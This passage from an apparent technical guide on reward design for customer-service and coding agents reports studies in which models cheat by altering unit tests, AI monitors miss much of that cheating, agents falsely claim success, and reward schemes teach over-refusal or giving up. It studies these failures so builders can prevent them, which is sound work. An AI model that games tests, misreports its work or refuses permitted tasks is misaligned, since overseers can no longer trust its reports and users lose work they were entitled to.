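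Final-state scoring also penalizes irreversible mistakes too lightly. Suppose that confirming the order number with the customer lowers the reward by 0.02 because it lengthens the conversation, but prevents an irreversible wrong refund in 1% of cases. Under pass/fail scoring, preventing those refunds raises the expected reward by only 0.01, so training discourages the check, whether the mistake would cost the shop $80 or $80,000. If an irreversible mistake scored −10 instead of 0, the gain would be 0.11 and training would encourage the check.

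Practice at repair cannot replace such checks. Dokme and colleagues analysed 30 BFCL attempts step by step and could identify exactly when repair became impossible for nine mistakes. In all nine cases, repair became impossible as soon as the agent took the mistaken action.

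## Impossible tasks and the reward for stopping

Some tasks are impossible even for an agent that makes no mistakes. For example, a customer might ask for a refund on headphones that arrived ninety days ago, long after the shop's return window closed. The agent should look up the delivery date, tell the customer why she can't have a refund, and leave the records unchanged.

### Rewarding only completed refunds

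Suppose the grader gives 1 if the database shows the refund and 0 otherwise. If none of eight rollouts produces a refund, all eight score 0, and the agent learns nothing from them because their scores are identical. An agent that explains the rule to the customer scores the same as one that falsely tells her the money is on its way.

The result is worse if the agent can fool the grader. Suppose in one rollout the agent gets the refund through by entering false information about the order. That rollout is the group's only success, so it gets a large positive advantage, and training encourages the false entry and discourages any honest refusals in the other seven. Cheating is the only way to earn the reward on an impossible task, whereas honest successes would earn the same reward on a possible one.

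Impossible tasks are a good way to detect cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) adapts tasks from two public programming benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench. Each task has a written specification and unit tests, which are short programs that check the agent's code. A language model altered the unit tests to contradict the specification, either by changing one expected value ("one-off") or by adding a check that contradicted an existing one ("conflicting"). The researchers told the agents to follow the specification, leave the unit tests alone, and stop if they found a flawed one. Code that follows the specification fails, so an agent can pass only by changing the tests or by fitting its code to them.

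Zhong and colleagues checked that the SWE-bench tasks were impossible by running the altered tests on the original correct solution and on the unchanged code. They discarded any alteration that either version passed, which removed 8.8% of the one-off alterations and 3.4% of the conflicting ones.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks, which involve a single file. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. The models also cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easy, so difficulty alone does not explain the cheating.

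Instructions made a large difference on the simpler tasks. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under the loosest instructions, which asked it to pass all the tests, and 1% of the time under the strictest, which told it to stop and explain any flaw. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, stricter instructions lowered its cheating rate only from 66% to 54%.

Giving agents a way to end the attempt helped more on those harder tasks. In the main experiment, an agent that failed the tests received feedback and had to keep going, even though its instructions told it to stop if a test was flawed. When the researchers let agents end the attempt by flagging the task for a human, the cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for OpenAI's o3. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. The option slightly lowered performance on the original tasks. An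 environment builder who wants agents to stop should therefore give them an action that ends the attempt.

Results for later models vary widely. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports 120 attempts per model at impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, and they reported the contradictory test in 238 of their 240 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 103 of its 120 attempts and clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 19 of those. It did not choose the shortcut in any of 200 written dilemmas, so its stated choices were a poor guide to its behaviour.

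Cheating also occurs on ordinary coding tests. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reports the share of SWE-Bench Pro tasks on which a model cheated at least once. The share rose from 1.9% for GPT-5.1 to 68.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 24.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73.5% for Claude Fable 5. It then fell with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. These comparisons are rough because the models did not all run under the same conditions, but they suggest that a builder should test each new model for cheating.

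A second model that reads the rollouts may miss some of the cheating. Zhong and colleagues used two Claude models as monitors, which detected 86–89% of it on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. In some of the missed cases, the agent had given a plausible technical reason for following the faulty test.

### How ordinary RL reduces refusals

An agent that never cheats may still learn to answer when it should stop. To study this, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, took 40,307 competition maths problems and had a language model, o3-mini, make unanswerable versions. It could remove a necessary fact, make one vague, add an unrealistic condition, refer to something absent from the problem, or delete the question. In one altered problem, a set of the numbers from 1 to 2015 became a set of "some positive integers". Every problem included an instruction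 to reply "I don't know" if the model solving it did not know the answer.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the unanswerable problems in one test set before RL, and 8% after RL on answerable problems alone. After the same kind of training, the four models in the study refused between 0% and 16% of questions across three test sets of unanswerable questions.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones. The reward was 1 for correctly answering an answerable problem or refusing an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise. The table compares this training with ordinary RL. The first two columns show refusals on Shi and colleagues' own unanswerable problems, and the others show accuracy on two sets of answerable problems.

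| Model | Refusals, ordinary RL | Refusals, 10% mix | MATH-500, ordinary RL | MATH-500, 10% mix | AMC 2023, ordinary RL | AMC 2023, 10% mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 73% | 70% | 70% | 55% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% | 90% | 72% | 72% | 57% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 75% | 43% | 40% | 15% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 1% | 70% | 70% | 57% | 47% |

Training with a small share of unanswerable problems made three of the four models refuse far more often than before training. The smallest model refused most unanswerable problems only when they made up 30% of the training problems. Scores fell only slightly on most answerable tests, but they fell 3 to 10 points on the AMC competition, which has only 40 problems.

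A 50% share of unanswerable problems reduced accuracy on answerable ones more than a 30% share did. Average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama, but barely changed for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Qwen2.5-7B refused about 95% of unanswerable problems with either share, so the larger share didn't improve its refusal rate. Some of the drop in accuracy may have come from less practice, because the unanswerable problems replaced answerable ones.

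Errors in the data may also have contributed. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of o3-mini's alterations and judged 87% correct. Some of the incorrect ones left the problem solvable, so rewarding a refusal would have taught the model to give up when an answer existed.

Shi and colleagues also report that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge beyond maths. With the 10% mix, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, up from 9%. But all the answerable test questions were mathematical, so a model that refused every factual question would have scored just as well. The result therefore does not show that the model could tell which factual questions had answers.

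### Is refusal cheap to teach?

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) concluded that training a model to refuse unanswerable questions is straightforward and does not harm its other abilities. Unanswerable problems from Shi and colleagues made up a quarter of their maths training, and they also trained the model on trivia and questions that needed long answers. For short questions, they gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer.

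Qwen3-4B's refusal rate on the unanswerable maths problems rose from 5.5% to between 74% and 78%, depending on how the researchers treated its written reasoning. The other model, MiMo-7B, also refused more often, and its score on the 2024 AIME maths competition rose from 49.2% to at least 65%.

The evidence that refusal training is harmless is weaker for Qwen3-4B. In one version, its scores on two years of the AIME fell from 62.5% to 55.0% and from 50.0% to 43.3%. Wang and colleagues suspect that their training data was worse than the original model's. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, the same version's wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 5.0% and its correct answers from 2.7% to 0.7%. A user who wants to avoid false answers would probably accept that trade-off.

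The researchers' most important result for builders came from a separate experiment, in which half the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" when a question was unanswerable. When the researchers removed this instruction from every test prompt, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions was zero. An agent that learns to stop in a simulated shop may therefore fail to stop in a real one whose instructions don't mention the option. The researchers recommend including the instruction wherever refusals matter. Builders should also test without it to find out what the agent has learned.

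Neither study involved tools or a customer. Some of the maths problems lack a fact that a person could have supplied, so they would be underspecified requests if there were someone to ask. In the late refund case, no facts are missing, but the shop's rules forbid the refund.

### When an agent should stop

Suppose a true claim of success earns 1, stopping earns 0, and a false claim of success costs λ. If the agent's chance of being right is p, claiming success has an expected reward of

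p − λ(1 − p)

Stopping is better when this is below zero, which happens when

p < λ / (1 + λ)

With no penalty for falsely claiming success, the confidence threshold for making the claim is zero, so the agent never does better by stopping. A penalty (λ) of 1 raises the threshold to 50%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. If one false promise of a refund does as much harm as three correct refunds do good, λ should be 3, and the agent should claim success only when it is at least 75% sure.

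*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes the same rule but derives the penalty from the confidence threshold. The tester chooses a threshold t, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" scores 0. Setting λ to t/(1 − t) makes λ/(1 + λ) equal to t. (The paper gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but its formula gives 3.) Of ten popular tests that the paper reviews, including SWE-bench, nine give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

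The proposal also states the threshold in the instructions, so one model can adjust its caution to the task. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes earlier training methods that fix the penalty instead, such as TruthRL, which sets λ to 1, and Reinforced Hesitation, which trains a separate model for each value. A shop that wanted more caution about large refunds than small ones would need a model that could follow a stated threshold.

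The rule also applies to group-relative training. Suppose that in eight rollouts of one task, the agent succeeds in three, stops in two and falsely claims success in three.

| Penalty λ | Stop if chance is below | Advantage: success | Advantage: stop | Advantage: false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| 1 | 50% | +1.15 | 0 | −1.15 |
| 3 | 75% | +0.98 | +0.42 | −1.26 |
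| 9 | 90% | +0.86 | +0.64 | −1.29 |

The agent claimed success in six rollouts and was right in three of them (50%). Training therefore discourages stopping when the threshold is below 50% and encourages it when the threshold is higher. If false claims of success carry no penalty, they earn the same reward as stopping honestly.

A penalty for false claims can discourage an agent from attempting hard tasks. Environment buyers accept tasks that an agent solves only 2–3% of the time. If every failed attempt ends in a false claim, a penalty of λ = 1 encourages the agent to stop on any task it solves less than half the time. To keep it trying on a task with a 3% success rate, λ would have to be below about 0.03.

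The grader can reduce this problem by penalising false claims rather than failed attempts. An agent that tries, checks the result and reports that it failed then scores 0, the same as one that stopped at once, so it loses nothing by trying. In the formula, p is then the chance that the agent's final claim is true, given everything it has checked. For the late refund, the agent can find out whether the refund is possible by looking up the delivery date.

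If the agent never stops, every rollout of the impossible refund scores −λ, so the agent cannot learn from the penalty that stopping is better. A few demonstrations of stopping before RL could help, as with repairs.

### When a reward for stopping teaches giving up

A builder can also give correct stopping its own reward, as Shi and colleagues did. Suppose completing a possible task earns 1, correctly stopping on an impossible one earns 1, and everything else earns 0. The agent can complete 40% of the possible tasks. The table shows its average reward if it always tries, if it always stops, and if it can tell the two kinds of task apart.

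| Share of impossible tasks | Always tries | Always stops | Tells them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

When 10% of tasks are impossible, always trying earns an average reward of 0.36, compared with 0.10 for always stopping. When half are impossible, always trying earns 0.20 and always stopping earns 0.50. Trying only the possible tasks and stopping on the rest is best in every case, but the agent first has to discover how to tell them apart, and stopping at once is much easier to learn. Wang and colleagues saw changes in a similar order in their trivia training, where one model's wrong answers dropped steeply in the first 40 steps and its correct answers increased noticeably only later.

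If the agent completes a fraction *a* of the possible tasks, the two simple strategies earn the same reward when the share of impossible tasks is *a*/(1 + *a*). This break-even share is 29% for this agent, 44% for one that completes 80% of possible tasks, and about 5% for one that completes 5%. A task set that is safe for a strong agent can therefore teach a weak one to give up.

This outcome is a risk but does not always occur. Shi and colleagues trained a Llama model on a set of problems, half of them unanswerable. Its refusal rate reached 98%, but it still solved about 25% of the answerable test problems, so it had not learned to refuse everything.

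Chen and colleagues at Amazon gave no reward for stopping in Bench2Robust because they feared that rewarding escalation would encourage agents to stop too early. Rough arithmetic supports their concern. In the last phase of their training, a quarter of the assigned scenarios were no-path scenarios, in which the agent should escalate. With written guidance, their untrained 4B model completed about 37% of held-out tasks under faults. If a correct stop had earned 1, giving up at the first error would have earned about 0.25 per faulty rollout in that phase, and persisting about 0.28 (75% of 0.37). A slightly weaker agent would have earned more by giving up.

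Their choice left the opposite problem, because an agent gained nothing by escalating correctly. The share of training rollouts that ended in escalation rose from 23.7% before the no-path scenario appeared to 33.3% in later phases. But the model's instructions told it to transfer the customer once other options had failed, and these percentages do not show whether the escalations were correct. The researchers do not claim that the agent learned when to stop.

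One compromise is to reward correct stopping, but less than completion. With a stopping reward below 0.4, the agent that completes 40% of possible tasks earns more by always trying than by always stopping, even when half the tasks are impossible.

### Credit for doing nothing

Some graders reward stopping even though their builders didn't intend it. τ-bench includes requests that the agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable plane ticket. The correct outcome is an unchanged database, which is also the result when an agent does nothing. Zhu, Jin and colleagues tested an agent that returned only empty responses in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025). It passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%.

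In training, such a grader would reward an agent for doing nothing. An agent that always acted would have to complete 61% of the remaining tasks to earn as much reward as one that never replied.

The same weakness affects the late refund. If the grader checks only that the database has not changed, it gives a score of 1 to an agent that explains the rule, one that ignores the customer, and one that falsely promises her the money. Zhu and colleagues argue that an agent should be able to pass a task only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure. A better grader would also require the agent to look up the delivery date and tell the customer the correct reason, without promising a refund. It would then give no credit to an agent that stopped because it was confused.

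### Matched possible and impossible tasks

Even a careful grader can't stop an agent from learning superficial signs of impossibility. If every customer in the impossible tasks mentions an old order and no customer in the possible ones does, the agent can refuse correctly without checking any dates. A builder can prevent this with matched twins, which are two versions of a task that differ only in the fact that decides the outcome. For example, the customer asks for a refund on headphones in the same words both times. The order record shows that they arrived nine days ago in one version and ninety in the other, so the agent has to read the date to know what to do.

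Pairing each impossible task with a possible twin also makes over-stopping easy to measure. An agent that always stops gets every impossible version right but every possible version wrong, while an agent that always tries fails every impossible version and may fail some possible ones too. Both agents score zero if a test gives credit only for handling both versions of a task correctly.

Training on equal numbers of solvable and impossible versions would make half the tasks impossible, and always stopping earns more at that share than at any lower one. The builder can lower the share by adding ordinary solvable tasks. For example, if 100 pairs of twins are combined with 300 other solvable tasks, 20% of the set is impossible. An agent that completes 40% of the possible tasks would then earn an average of 0.32 per task by always trying and 0.20 by always stopping.

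*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) describes a way to produce such pairs automatically. The researchers identify the tools that a solvable task depends on and remove them, so the agent should stop. In the shop, an ordinary refund request would be paired with the same request without a refund tool. People checked 283 of the altered tasks and confirmed that over 94% were infeasible. In the rest, the agent may still have had a way to finish, and a grader that expected it to stop would penalise a correct solution.

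An agent learns different things from a missing refund tool and a closed return window. If the tool is missing, the agent has to notice that it can't issue the refund, and it has little opportunity to break the rules. If the tool works but the rules forbid using it, the agent has to refrain from an action that would appear to satisfy the customer. A task set that makes tasks impossible only by removing tools would therefore give the agent no practice at refusing the ninety-day refund.

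## Requests that a question can settle

A customer buys two pairs of headphones, one black and one silver, and returns neither. She then asks for a refund for "the headphones." Only she knows which pair she means, so the agent has to guess unless it asks her.

### Removing a detail from a complete request

A builder can start from a task with a complete request, in which the customer asks for a refund on the silver pair. The builder deletes the colour from the customer's message and makes sure the database contains both orders. The unchanged grader still checks for a refund on the silver pair. The simulated customer keeps the original instruction but reveals the colour only if the agent asks.

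In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues at Scale (2026) automate this with a language model that splits an instruction into separate pieces of information and sorts them into four kinds.

| Kind | What the agent lacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The result the user wants | "Write the summary", without saying for whom or how long |
| Constraint | A rule, limit or threshold | "List top customers", without saying top by what |
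| Input | The file, record or system to use | "Use the latest dataset", without saying which |
| Context | Background needed to interpret the request | "Send the report to the team", without saying which team |

The model also estimates how necessary each piece is to the task (criticality) and how easily an agent could work it out (guessability), both on a scale from 0 to 1. The best pieces to remove are those with a high criticality × (1 − guessability).

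These estimates can be wrong, so agents attempt each altered task several times without help. The task is "outcome-critical" if every attempt fails, "divergent" if results vary, and "benign" if the agents reliably succeed. Some deletions create a different task instead of an incomplete one. For example, deleting the age range from a request for all users aged 18 to 34 leaves a clear request for all users. Of 233 candidates from one benchmark, Pu and colleagues classified 146 as outcome-critical, 54 as divergent and 15 as benign, and rejected 18 as new tasks.

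The final set has 285 variants of tasks from three benchmarks, which cover office work, tool use and programming. The 70 benign variants show whether an agent asks needless questions. However, the labels depend on which agents made the attempts, and a stronger agent might find a "critical" file by itself.

The method in *EnvFactory* (2026) starts with a set of tools and writes a natural, sometimes ambiguous request that requires them. An agent then works through the request with a simulated user to produce a verified sequence of tool calls. To produce the reference solution, a filter removes redundant calls and unnecessary exchanges with the user, including questions the agent didn't need to ask.

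### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose there is a 70% chance, based on the order history, that the customer means the silver pair. The agent scores 1 for the right refund and 0 for the wrong one, and it loses 0.1 for asking a question because that takes up her time. It would score 0.9 by asking and an average of 0.7 by guessing. If the chance were 95%, guessing would average 0.95, which is more than the 0.9 from asking, so the agent should refund the silver pair without asking.

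In general, if p is the chance that the likelier reading is right and c is the cost of a question, the agent should ask when

p < 1 − c

A wrong refund may be worse than none. If it carries a penalty of λ, the expected reward for guessing is p − λ(1 − p), and the agent should ask when (1 + λ)(1 − p) is greater than c. With λ = 3 and p = 0.95, the expected reward for guessing is 0.8, so the question is worth asking after all.

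The grader therefore has to penalise both needless questions and failures to ask when a question was needed. If needless questions carry no penalty, asking never scores lower than guessing, and nothing discourages an agent from questioning a customer whose request was clear. If only needless questions are penalised, an agent scores best by never asking.

Even with the right penalties, lucky guesses add noise to training. Suppose that in a group of eight rollouts, four ask and score 0.9 each, while four guess and three of them are right. The advantage is +0.24 for asking, +0.56 for a right guess and −2.62 for the wrong one. Training favours asking here only because one guess failed. If each guess has a 70% chance of being right, all four succeed 24% of the time (0.7⁴), and training then discourages asking. A builder can reduce this noise by choosing details that are hard to guess when removing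 information from the request.

### Tests with several gaps

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) designed tasks in which guessing rarely works. The 300 tasks, half in programming and half in writing database queries, contain 1,131 gaps that people inserted by hand. A detail is missing in 42% of the gaps, a phrase has several meanings in 36%, and two instructions conflict in 22%. Each gap must have one definite answer that the agent cannot find or easily guess. The headphones example would not qualify, because a random choice would be right half the time. Requiring a definite answer also excludes cases that no question can settle.

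A task entered the set only if agents that couldn't ask questions passed it at most 5% of the time and at least one model passed it close to 90% of the time when every gap was filled. Most gaps become visible only once the agent starts work. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the written request.

The agent asks questions through a tool. Behind it, a language model compares each question with a list of the task's gaps and returns the stored answer if one matches. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". The main score, Ask-F1, combines the share of questions that were useful (precision) with the share of gaps that the agent asked about (recall):

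Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions to find four of five gaps has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so it scores 14.5%.

The table shows the share of tasks that each model passed at least once in three attempts.

| Model | Database, complete request | Database, must ask | Programming, complete request | Programming, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
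| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

Later models did slightly better. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 27% of all the tasks and GPT-5.5 passed 29%, compared with 24% for Opus 4.6.

The collapse is real, but models miss any single gap less often than it suggests. A task has about four gaps, and an agent must resolve them all to pass. If it finds each one 61% of the time, it finds all four in about 14% of attempts. At least one of three attempts then succeeds about 36% of the time, which is close to Opus 4.6's score on the database tasks.

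The models also failed in different ways. In the database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14% of the gaps, but 55% of its questions were useful. Gemini asked about 59% of the gaps, and 36% of its questions were useful. In the programming tasks, no model in the table asked about more than 37% of the gaps.

### Complete requests belong in the test too

Every scored task in HiL-Bench contains gaps, so the benchmark doesn't show whether an agent would act on a clear request without asking questions. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tested this by making about half the tasks incomplete in two simulated settings, an online shop and a household. If an agent asked about an incomplete request, it received the original goal and continued.

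Matsnev instructed agents to rate how incomplete each request was, separately from their confidence in the next action, and to ask a question when the incompleteness rating reached 0.5. The F1 score for the decision to ask, averaged over five models, was 0.68 in the household and 0.46 in the shop. Two simpler prompts that used a single confidence rating scored lower in both.

But an agent that asked every time would have a precision of about 50% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 0.67. By F1, the new prompt was therefore no better than constant asking in the household, and worse in the shop. F1 gives no credit for correctly acting without asking. In the household, the models made the right decision in 68% of tasks on average, while constant asking would be right in only about half. In the shop, they were right in 49%. A builder who uses F1 should therefore also report how often the agent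 acts on a complete request without asking.

The best threshold also differed between models. In the household setting, raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 increased DeepSeek-v3.2's F1 from 0.72 to 0.88, but the same change reduced the share of incomplete requests that GPT-5.1 asked about from 48% to 4%.

### How much each question gains

Pu and colleagues measure whether agents ask questions and how much those questions help. For the second, they divide the percentage-point gain in success by the number of questions asked across all attempts. The table shows results on 100 incomplete tool-use tasks, again with three attempts per task.

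| Model | Complete request | Incomplete, cannot ask | Incomplete, can ask | Attempts with a question | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% | 0.15 |

GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points, but Sonnet needed fewer than half as many questions. But asking selectively doesn't always work. On the programming tasks, Sonnet asked in only 11% of attempts and gained nothing, while GPT-5.2 asked in 81% and gained 22 points.

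Gain per question is useful for comparing agents that reach similar success rates. On its own, it would give a high score to an agent that asks one very valuable question and then guesses at everything else.

### Goals, context and unstated rules

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares seven versions of each of 48 tasks. One version is complete, and in each of the other six, the goal, the context or the constraints are ambiguous or missing. Five models each ran every version three times in each of four harnesses (the software that manages a model's tools and context), for 20,160 runs in total. A run succeeds if the agent completes the original task and obeys all its constraints.

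| Version | Completed | Obeyed constraints | Succeeded | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
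| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

No one answered the agents' questions. For the last column, Huang and colleagues took each run in which the agent asked a question and replaced its result with the average for the same model, harness and task when the request was complete. This method needs no simulated user, but it assumes that one question gets the agent all the information it needs.

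Missing goals did more harm than ambiguous ones when agents could not ask questions, but ambiguous goals did more harm once they could. A missing goal is hard to overlook, while an agent can act on a plausible reading of a vague one. Similarly, Pu and colleagues found that agents often made a confident wrong assumption when a detail was replaced with a phrase such as "the file", whereas deleting the detail completely could make the gap easier to notice.

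When constraints were missing, agents finished the work as often as they did with complete instructions, but every completed run broke a rule that the request no longer stated. Suppose the headphones shop requires a manager's approval for refunds above $50, and the builder deletes every mention of this rule. An agent that refunds $80 fails, although nothing suggested that it should ask. Penalising this failure trains the agent to ask about rules in general, even on tasks with no hidden ones. A fairer task would leave a sign of the rule, such as an empty "approved by" field in the refund form.

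As with tool failures, success on complete requests was a poor guide to success on incomplete ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates of the five models on complete requests but ranked fourth and fifth on incomplete ones. The harness also affected how often agents asked questions. When requests were incomplete, agents asked in 26.6% of runs in one harness and in 8.5–10.7% in the other three. A builder who wants to measure a model's judgement should therefore keep the harness fixed or test several harnesses.

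### When an answer comes too late

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, studied how the value of an answer changes during a task. They took 84 of Pu and colleagues' variants and measured how many steps each model needed with the complete request. They then withheld one detail and supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of that number of steps. The agents could not ask for it. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

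| Missing detail | From the start | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool use | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Input, tool use | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| Goal, programming | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| Input, programming | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

In the tool-use tasks, learning the goal helped a great deal 10% of the way through and not at all by 70%. The researchers think this is because an agent builds on its assumptions as it works, and a late answer can't recover the steps that depended on a wrong one. They also claim that an answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than never asking, but their figures don't support this as a general rule. In the programming tasks, even the latest answers helped. The clearest harm came from supplying the input late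 in the tool-use tasks, where the difference was about two of 28 combinations of model and task.

In the refund task, asking which pair the customer meant doesn't help if the agent has already refunded the wrong one and the shop can't get the money back. Asking before checking the order history can be too early, since the history might show that she has already returned one pair. The best time to ask is after the lookup and before the first change to the records, which a grader can check from the log of tool calls.

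Gulati and colleagues also let three models decide when to ask, in 100 office sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

### Rewarding useful questions

Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B by RL to ask better questions, once on 120 database tasks and once on 120 programming tasks. The agent received a reward of 0.3 for each question about an unresolved gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end, it also received a reward equal to the share of the task's gaps it had asked about.

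This reward is generous towards questions. In a task with four gaps, finding a new one is worth 0.3 immediately and 0.25 at the end. If a question has a chance x of finding one, it is worth asking when

0.55x > 0.1(1 − x)

This is true whenever x is above about 15%, so the agent can gain from asking even when five out of six questions are useless. The researchers chose this imbalance so that a model that rarely asks questions would try asking more. A builder could raise the penalty later in training, once the agent asks often enough.

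On 30 held-out tasks in each field, the trained models found more gaps and asked a larger share of useful questions. They also passed more tasks, even though the reward included nothing for completing them. The model trained on database tasks asked better questions in programming tasks, and vice versa, although both models improved less outside their own field.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general ability to detect uncertainty it can't resolve alone. The improvement in precision supports this, because a model that had only learned to ask more would probably have wasted more questions. But the tasks in both fields had the same question tool, and every task had three to five gaps. The model may have learned to expect gaps, which would help in both fields but hurt on requests that have none. A better test would include tasks without gaps in both the training and test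 sets, and add a different kind of work, such as customer service.

### Real users are less obliging

In all these tests, answers are easier to get than they often are in an office. Pu and colleagues' simulated user has the original instruction, and the question tool in HiL-Bench returns the exact detail the agent needs. A real customer may misread the question, reply a day later or not know which order number is which. NoisyAgent's simulated users are closer to real customers because they can be vague or change their minds.

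The calculation for the two pairs of headphones shows why this matters. Suppose the customer gives a usable answer only with probability a, and the agent has to guess otherwise. Asking then earns

a + (1 − a)p − c

Suppose the agent's guess is right with probability p = 85%, a correct result earns a reward of 1, and asking a question lowers the reward by 0.1. If the customer always gives a usable answer, the agent should ask, because its expected reward is 0.9 instead of 0.85. If she gives one only half the time and the agent guesses otherwise, the expected reward from asking is 0.825, so the agent should guess without asking. An agent trained only with users who always give usable answers will therefore ask too often with real users.

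Simulated users can also be less helpful than people. The tool in HiL-Bench rejects questions that are too broad, fills at most one gap at a time, and failed to recognise 9% of valid questions in a check against human labels. A colleague might answer a broad question with all the missing details at once. The fixed replies also reveal whether the builder removed something, so an agent can learn to probe for deleted details, a habit that has no use outside the simulation.

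Builders can vary how clearly, quickly and completely the simulated customer replies, and compare a sample of its conversations with real ones. None of these studies compared its results with those of real users, so the size of the error is unknown.

### Stating an assumption instead

Some users would rather have an agent make a sensible assumption and say so than stop to ask. Pu and colleagues came closest to testing this, by telling Sonnet 4.5 how busy its user was. When told that the user was sitting beside it waiting to help, the agent asked 266 questions in 300 attempts, and its average score for partial completion rose from 39.3% without questions to 64.9%. When told that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure, it asked 124 questions and scored 56.0%. The agent could therefore adjust how often it interrupted, and its score was about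 nine points lower when it asked fewer than half as many questions. But the executive was only a sentence in the agent's instructions, so the experiment doesn't show what busy people prefer.

Whether an assumption is better than a question depends on how easily the user can correct it. Suppose the likelier reading is right with probability p, correcting a wrong assumption reduces the reward from 1 by r, and asking reduces it by c. Acting on the likelier reading and saying so then earns 1 − (1 − p)r on average, which is better than asking when (1 − p)r is less than c.

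The shop's rules require the agent to describe a refund and get the customer's agreement before making it, so the agent can write, "I'll refund the silver pair, $80, to your card. Is that right?" If she meant the black pair, correcting the agent takes one more exchange, which reduces the reward by, say, 0.1. At p = 70%, this approach earns 0.97, compared with 0.9 for asking a separate question first. If the agent mentions its assumption only after making the refund, a customer who meant the other pair may be unable to undo it. In that case, r is close to 1 and mentioning the assumption earns little more than guessing silently.

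A grader that counts only direct questions would mark the first message as a failure to ask, although it gives the customer the same chance to clarify the request. The builder should therefore give credit for a stated assumption if the simulated customer can correct it before the agent changes any records.

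## Cases on which competent judges disagree

An agent can ask a customer which headphones she means, but some disputes remain even when the agent has every relevant fact. For example, a customer may want to return headphones with slightly worn ear pads to a shop that refuses items showing "more than ordinary use". Competent judges can look at the same photographs of the pads and disagree about whether the wear is more than ordinary.

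Suppose ten experienced support managers read the same file. Six would refund her $80 because anyone who tries out headphones for a week wears the pads a little, and four would refuse because the shop can no longer sell the pair as new. The rule's wording supports both readings. The shop's owner could end the dispute by rewriting the rule, but that would be a new decision rather than a fact the agent had overlooked.

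### Other reasons for a six–four split

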